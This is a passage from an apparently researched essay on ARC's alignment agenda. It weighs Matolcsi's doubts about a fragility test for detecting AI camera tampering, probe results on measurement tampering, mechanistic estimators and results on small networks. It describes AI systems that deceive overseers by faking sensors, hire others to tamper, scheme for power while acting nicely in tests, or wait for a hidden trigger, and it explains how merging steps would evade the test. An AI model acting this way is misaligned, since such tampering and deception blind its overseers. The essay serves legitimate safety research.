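Matolcsi thinks the proposal is clever and may be useful in some cases, but his first doubt is that nobody knows how to carry it out. If the AI wrote its plans in English, people could delete half the sentences and look at the new predictions, but he assumes a powerful AI's plans might be in a notation no human can read. Even then, he expects crude deletions, or random noise in the AI's activations, could expose some contradictions. Researchers sometimes call this "getting the AI drunk", and he supports work on it.

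But none of this requires heuristic explanations, and Matolcsi never saw why they would be an especially good tool for the job. As he understands it, ARC hoped that a good explanation would offer a more principled way to remove parts of the reasons why a plan works, but he knows of no concrete proposal for doing so. ARC's work on mechanistic anomaly detection kept looking for unusual reasons, and fragility always felt to him like an idea ARC tacked on after realising that the original method fails on unfamiliar events.

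Matolcsi says that his account, in which the test deletes actions, may be a straw man of a version that deletes parts of the explanation, and he asks anyone who knows the proposal's history to correct him. The two-sensor method gives some support to this other reading. It omits terms such as Var(t) from an explanation and never deletes an action, so on paper its link to heuristic explanations is quite direct. But it doesn't supply the missing procedure, because it needs an explanation of the predictor to start with.

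Roger and colleagues, who credit ARC with inspiring their arguments, had already published the idea in 2023. They describe an AI that hacks one of two cameras and leaves the footage blatantly inconsistent. They were unsure how to exploit this, or whether the idea was fully coherent, but they tested a simple version. They trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) to distinguish trusted examples from ones in which the measurements contradicted each other, which in the diamond data is strong evidence of tampering. Then they applied the probe to cases where every measurement looked good.

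The probe scored 0.93 on the diamond programs. It was also the best method on a set of stories about AIs that might deceive an auditor, though it was far from perfect there. It did worse than the simplest methods on a dataset about whether code is correct, but that dataset isn't a fair test of fragility because failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in it.

These results suggest that partly failed tampering can resemble successful tampering, at least inside small models from 2023. But the experimenters had examples of partial tampering to learn from, and nothing in their data was trying to evade the probe. They warn that an AI with a reason to avoid contradictions would produce very few of them. They suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or train a model to tamper in a safe environment. A reliable way to delete parts of a plan would be more convenient, since it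 could turn any suspicious plan into many half-finished ones.

### Too many partial plans

A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ possible parts. For 40 actions this is about 1.1 trillion, and a predictor that tried a thousand a second would need about 35 years to try them all. Matolcsi lists this as an obvious objection but isn't very worried, because he expects some efficient search to be good enough.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the AI fakes each camera in r independent ways, so that a fake fails only if the test removes all r of them. If the test keeps each action with probability one half, the chance that exactly one camera's fake survives is

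$$2\cdot 2^{-r}\,(1-2^{-r}).$$

This is 50% for r = 1 and about 6% for r = 5. Even with ten backups for each camera, it is about 0.2%, so finding a contradiction by random deletion would take roughly 500 attempts on average.

Backups are therefore a weak defence against the test. Combining the steps would be much more effective. If one command sends the same false picture to both cameras, deleting it removes both fakes at once, so no search through subsets can find a half-finished version. Roger and colleagues also acknowledge that some kinds of tampering may never leave evidence, even when they fail.

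### Getting somebody else to tamper

Matolcsi's third doubt is that the AI can combine the steps especially easily by hiring people to tamper with the cameras or building another AI to do it. They do the whole job, or none of it if the test deletes the hiring, so the pictures are unlikely to contradict each other and the test treats the plan as honest.

As Matolcsi understands it, heuristic explanations are supposed to help here. An explanation of why the cameras show a diamond would include the fact that the hired people will fake the first camera and the fact that they will fake the second. Deleting one of these facts would produce the contradiction, even though the AI took only one action.

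But such an explanation relies on other agents' goals, so ARC's researchers call it teleological. For example, Matolcsi expects to find food on a shop's shelves because the employees are fairly competent and stacking shelves is their job, though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. In a world full of agents, he sees no other concise way to explain events. The danger is that too much of an explanation may take this form. If it says only that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, it fits an AI that honestly guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras equally well, and it contains no separate facts about the two cameras to delete. The same problem arises if it says only that hired people competently do what they are paid to do. Matolcsi never learned how much teleological explanation ARC would allow.

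Matolcsi also doesn't understand what it would mean to delete parts of an explanation. When an AI honestly protects the diamond, the explanation depends partly on the fact that gravity is constant. He says he has no idea whether deleting that fact would make the predicted picture incoherent.

ARC's 2022 rule suggests a partial answer. Constant gravity helps to keep the diamond in place in practically every training case, so the rule would not allow deleting it. The rule could allow deleting "the hired people will fake the second camera", which contributes almost nothing. This still assumes that the explanation comes in such pieces, and an explanation based on the hired people's competence might not.

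In 2026, after returning to ARC, Christiano replied to the worry about delegation and largely agreed with it. If an AI builds another AI to do a job, both people and the first AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned and how it will generalise. He doesn't claim that an aligned AI is sure to align its successors or overcome its other challenges. ARC would help automated researchers the same way it tries to help human ones, by developing good alignment techniques for them to use. He describes the agenda as a way to align AI systems in the current paradigm and doesn't promise that it will work for all future systems.

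This limit seems reasonable for an honest AI that misjudges its successor. It is less satisfying for an AI that hires people because they will fake the cameras. That AI knows what they will do, and eliciting latent knowledge was meant to get such facts out of the model. Christiano was answering a general point about successors and hired humans, and he doesn't explain in his reply how the fragility test would catch an AI that tampers through others.

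### A robber who also tampers

Matolcsi's fourth doubt is about the false alarm in the table's last row. The method wrongly flags an AI for tampering when it honestly defends the cameras against a robber who is tampering with them, because a partial defence would leave one camera truthful and the other fake. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. He considers it somewhat serious, but he worries more that nobody knows how to implement any of the proposal.

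Roger and colleagues conceded the same point in 2023. They wrote that their approach can't distinguish an AI protecting the measurements from somebody successfully tampering with them, because evidence of tampering is plausible in both cases. They also expected interference by others not to matter in most scenarios.

The weakness is worse if people use the test to choose between plans. As Matolcsi describes it, the test removes only the AI's own actions, so there is nothing to remove if the AI's plan is to do nothing. If the robber then steals the diamond and fakes both cameras, the pictures agree and the plan passes, while a thorough defence against the same robber fails. Removing the robber's actions as well would expose the theft, because faking only one camera would leave a contradiction, but it would not clear the honest defence.

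The 0.93 on the diamond programs isn't enough to tell how a probe would handle such cases, because Roger and colleagues removed some examples before scoring the detectors. In those examples, the diamond was safe, but at least one measurement would have looked good even without it. They made up half of the data generated.

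## What the explanations must cover, and how ARC's leaders answered

Matolcsi's biggest fear is about what an explanation of a model's normal behaviour would have to contain. At ARC, he noticed that the team kept postponing its hardest questions until it could deal with empirical regularities, the unexplained patterns that a model learns from its data. He came to suspect that the plan would fail to deal with these regularities.

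GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons include an American election and the events that led to it, and none of that history is in the model's weights. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore has to accept the pairing as a brute fact about the training text. But if an explanation also accepted as a brute fact that a model behaves nicely when people ask it to, it would not help distinguish honest models from deceptive ones, because both behave that way during testing.

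### What to explain on a limited budget

In 2025 ARC wanted to score explanations with a loss function that measures how well they cover the things that matter, rather than draw a sharp line between the two cases. An automated search would improve the score until it had used a fixed percentage of the model's training compute. Deciding which facts to use this compute on is called capacity allocation. Ideally, the search would accept "Obama" after "Barack" almost as an axiom, but would break "the model behaves nicely in tests" into smaller claims, such as "the model wants power" and "acting nice in tests helps it get power", if the model reasons that way.

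To show how this could go wrong, Matolcsi describes a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two facts are connected. By most intuitive standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A loss function that rewards the connection could therefore make the search rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned. This can take arbitrarily more compute than training the model did, and the search may run out of compute before it gets to anything related to deception.

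Explaining only the model's own thinking doesn't solve this. That thinking probably can't be separated cleanly from the outside world, and it may also have many quirks whose causes the model doesn't know, as human psychology does. ARC might then try to explain only what the model understands. Matolcsi worries that this treats the model too much like a person. He can't see what it would mean for the tiny networks ARC was studying, which find the second-largest number in a list.

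ARC's other idea was to start from the harm. It assumed a catastrophe detector, C, that reliably judges whether an action is catastrophic but is too slow to run on every action. A fast detector could filter the model's actions, so assuming one would leave no problem to solve. The trusted model T from safe distillation might serve as C if it had enough time to think. ARC would join the untrusted model U to C, treat them as one computation, and explain why that computation so rarely outputs "catastrophic". The explanation would then need to cover only the parts of U that affect this output.

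Matolcsi doesn't think this gets ARC much closer. To find the relevant parts of U, the search has to trace the verdict back through C, and ARC had no actual plan for this. The approach is also close to circular. C's verdict comes from a very long chain of thought by a model that also learned from data, so the search would have to decide which parts of that reasoning to explain, which is capacity allocation again. Matolcsi also asks how anyone would know that T remains trustworthy after debating copies of itself for so long.

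### The replies of 2025

One commenter replied that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors, already makes these trade-offs. Without being told to, it memorises "Obama" but compresses falling apples and falling pears into a general rule, because that reduces the loss. The commenter argued that a suitable loss function for explanations could do the same, and accept as axioms only what training treats as axioms. A deceptive model's behaviour would not be among them, because the model deceives on purpose.

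Matolcsi was still unconvinced. He isn't very surprised that training allocates capacity well if it roughly favours simple models that fit the data, but a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out scheming. The search for explanations has a harder task, because it must reliably explain scheming, which neither improves the model's performance nor makes anything simpler, while leaving out all the other details that don't affect performance. The commenter's argument shows that some procedure can allocate capacity, since training does, but it gives much less reason to think that the same trade-offs would reveal a schemer's motives.

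The reply that appears to be Jacob Hilton's defends ARC's research on different grounds. He thinks the best case for it is the intermediate goal of developing a formal framework for heuristic arguments far enough that people can convincingly apply it to neural networks. He expects such a framework to be useful for something, much as a complete human understanding of networks would be. He treats MAD and LPE as proofs of concept that ARC may revise.

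Matolcsi answered that even this goal requires a way to handle empirical regularities, and asked for an example of a useful goal that doesn't. After talking to others, Hilton largely conceded the point, because any realistic model that poses alignment problems will have learned from real data. The only exception they found was LPE with formally defined inputs and a formally defined catastrophe, and they didn't find it especially compelling. A generative model that turns random noise into realistic prompts could define the inputs formally, but it would have to learn from real data, and its behaviour would then need explaining too. Hilton still thought it easier to develop explanations first, though he now saw some value in working on both problems in parallel.

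### Christiano's reply of 2026

In his reply about delegation, Christiano also called ARC's new answers bolder and more falsifiable than its 2025 answers, though not necessarily more comforting. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as empirical regularities. Christiano agreed that this was worrying, because anyone who accepts the queen's value as a brute fact could accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way.

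ARC now wants to explain everything that is purely computational and to learn only the data distribution from samples. Suppose a chess program is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen. The rules and players are fixed, so this number is a fact about computation, and ARC can't excuse a failure to predict it by calling it an empirical regularity. Christiano thinks ARC should be able to predict the number by analysing how the programs work, and more accurately than by playing out many games.

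Such a prediction would come from a mechanistic estimator, a procedure that predicts a model's average behaviour from its weights without assuming that unseen cases resemble sampled ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit whose average output, according to a simple argument, should be 0. The circuit nevertheless outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs checked. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would add only the checked inputs to its estimate of 0, which for a circuit with 20 input bits gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. It may give an estimate of 1 only if it has an explanation of why the circuit always outputs 1. This requirement is meant to guard against a model that behaves well on every input people try but misbehaves on others.

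ARC used to imagine a single estimator, G(X|π), for a quantity X given an explanation π. It now imagines a family of estimators, G_m(X|π), where m is the compute budget. The explanation can be empty if X is random, but if X concerns a trained network, it has to describe the structure that training produced. For a network with a trillion parameters, Christiano hopes that one explanation with roughly as many parameters will help answer typical questions about the network.

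The matching sampling principle, which ARC believes but hasn't proved, makes this more precise. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with parameters θ on an input x in a context c. The principle claims that for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor larger than θ, with which a mechanistic estimator G achieves

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

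in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. (Here ε is an error tolerance, unlike the ε in the flagging rule.) The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average over 1/ε² samples, so with ε = 0.01 the estimator has to match 10,000 samples. The context c is random because π could otherwise just contain the answer. A stronger version says that for any training procedure, some explaining procedure can find π in about the same amount of time. If finding π cost exactly as much as training, the total bill would double.

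This is why Christiano thinks ARC no longer needs capacity allocation to explain computation. ARC would learn the explanation π during training to make sense of the model as a whole, and the estimator G_m would handle the many unimportant details by using more compute. For instance, a circuit may depend on only 10 of its 100 input bits and, by chance, output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those 10 bits. The explanation identifies the 10 bits, and the estimator finds the 49% by checking the combinations.

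Facts about the outside world still have to come from data. If a model uses a calculator, ARC would learn from data that the calculator gives correct results, and use this to explain why the model is accurate, not why it believes it is. ARC's 2026 overview, a personal account by one of its researchers, defends treating data and models differently because training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them. Data from nature has not been optimised that way unless somebody has poisoned it.

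Christiano would distinguish "Obama" from niceness by preferring simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" is short to state, whereas "model M always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as M itself. The data might contain a simpler fact, that assistants in it behave nicely, but the explanation would still have to derive from M's parameters why M behaves like them. Christiano admits that this leaves open how to allocate capacity among the facts about the data. He wants to model roughly those that the AI could have learned, so the search would not have to derive Newton's theory either. ARC has worked less on this part, and he thinks it can wait until ARC knows whether it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

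The reply reasonably answers the worry that an explanation could accept good behaviour as a brute fact, but it does much less to resolve the doubts about MAD. An estimator of averages may predict that the diamond will stay on camera in 99.9% of cases, but MAD has to judge why it is on camera in one particular case. False positives remain a problem because somebody would still have to say how π divides into reasons and which of them a detector may leave out. Christiano says the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps, where ARC has to find the explanations. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he no longer followed the work closely enough to engage constructively.

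### Results on small networks

In 2025 Matolcsi had said he would be extremely impressed and surprised if ARC created one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that this would give him hope for realistic cases. If ARC explained networks for only one task, he would want to see the details before changing his mind.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of small trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, covering four kinds of task. Matolcsi contributed to it. *AlgZoo* examines three networks, all trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

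| Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Complete, in ARC's judgement |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete; roughly matches sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Incomplete; no adequate estimate of accuracy |

For the smallest network, researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the output follows a linear formula, then checked each region. This predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the method can't work for much larger networks. In the 432-parameter network, researchers identified what several neurons compute, including one that tracks the largest number so far. Most of the other neurons have denser connections, and nobody has turned this partial understanding into a good estimate. ARC would consider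 matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough.

ARC hasn't met Matolcsi's test. The worked examples cover one task, and people did much of the analysis by hand, whereas ARC wants an algorithm that finds explanations by itself.

Work on networks with random weights has been more successful. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs, which are plain networks made of successive layers. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics of the neurons' activity layer by layer, including averages, covariances and, with more computation, relationships among three or four neurons at once.

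With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, they started to do worse than sampling once they tracked relationships among four neurons. The method did especially well on rare events. With roughly the compute needed for 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30%, whereas sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities that small.

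These successes test only part of the new plan, because a network with random weights has no learned structure to explain, so π can be empty. In 2025 ARC also reported substantial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer, which need an explanation, but it hadn't solved them. Wu and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and that handling trained networks will probably require access to the training history.

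ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes even the work on random networks as incomplete. Contestants must produce better estimates for networks with eight hidden layers, where ARC's own methods begin to perform poorly, and the prizes total at least $100,000. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, scheduled the results for 1 October 2026.

### Where MAD stands at ARC

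ARC's overview was still the newest post on ARC's blog in autumn 2026. It lists mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as an optional part of the plan, mostly set aside while ARC works on why models get low loss. MAD still lacks a well-defined conjecture, let alone serious evidence for one. The overview's author can't say how MAD would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Christiano still believes explanations will help ARC define loss functions in terms of the causes behind what people observe. In *Returning to ARC* he says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck.

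ARC now prioritizes estimating the probability of a catastrophe and training the model to reduce it. An attacker looks for a distribution of inputs that makes this probability large, and training changes the model to make it small. In ARC's simple example of how structure could help, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three chances separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

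Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* questions the assumption of independence. In his example, a model misbehaves only if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, the chance of a prompt having all three would be (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But if 1% of the extremely untrue prompts also had the other two properties, the chance would be 250,000 times higher, and a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no such prompt. ARC answered in 2025 that its estimates need only be as good as what the model itself knows, but Matolcsi never found out exactly what that means.

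A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that no test distribution would contain. In an old example of Christiano's, the model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, which nobody has yet factorised. A random string of 1,024 bits has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁸ chance of matching one of the factors, so even a perfect estimate would be far too small to influence training. In his 2026 reply, Christiano allows that a very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question itself. In this case the advice would presumably include the unknown factors.

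Postponing MAD also leaves the vault problem without its intended solution. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than C could fool C into passing a catastrophic output, just as the robber with the doctored cameras fools people. The overview gives this as one reason MAD would be valuable, and calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. Matolcsi doesn't expect MAD to solve alignment in the worst case, but he has more hope that it will produce anomaly-detection techniques useful alongside other safety methods.

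Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious agenda works at about 0%. He was nervous about sounding overconfident, but said the stakes are so high that he would have stayed at ARC had he thought the chance any higher. By his account, his colleagues usually gave 10–20%. Christiano's figure in 2026 is about 10%, but for a more specific outcome. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the methods to models trained on real data, and answer questions that sampling can't, all before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. This definition doesn't mention mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), so his 10% isn't an estimate of whether MAD will work. It also doesn't show that he has become less confident than Matolcsi's colleagues were, because his definition includes a deadline, which makes success harder. Christiano thinks that if ARC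 fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within six to twelve months.
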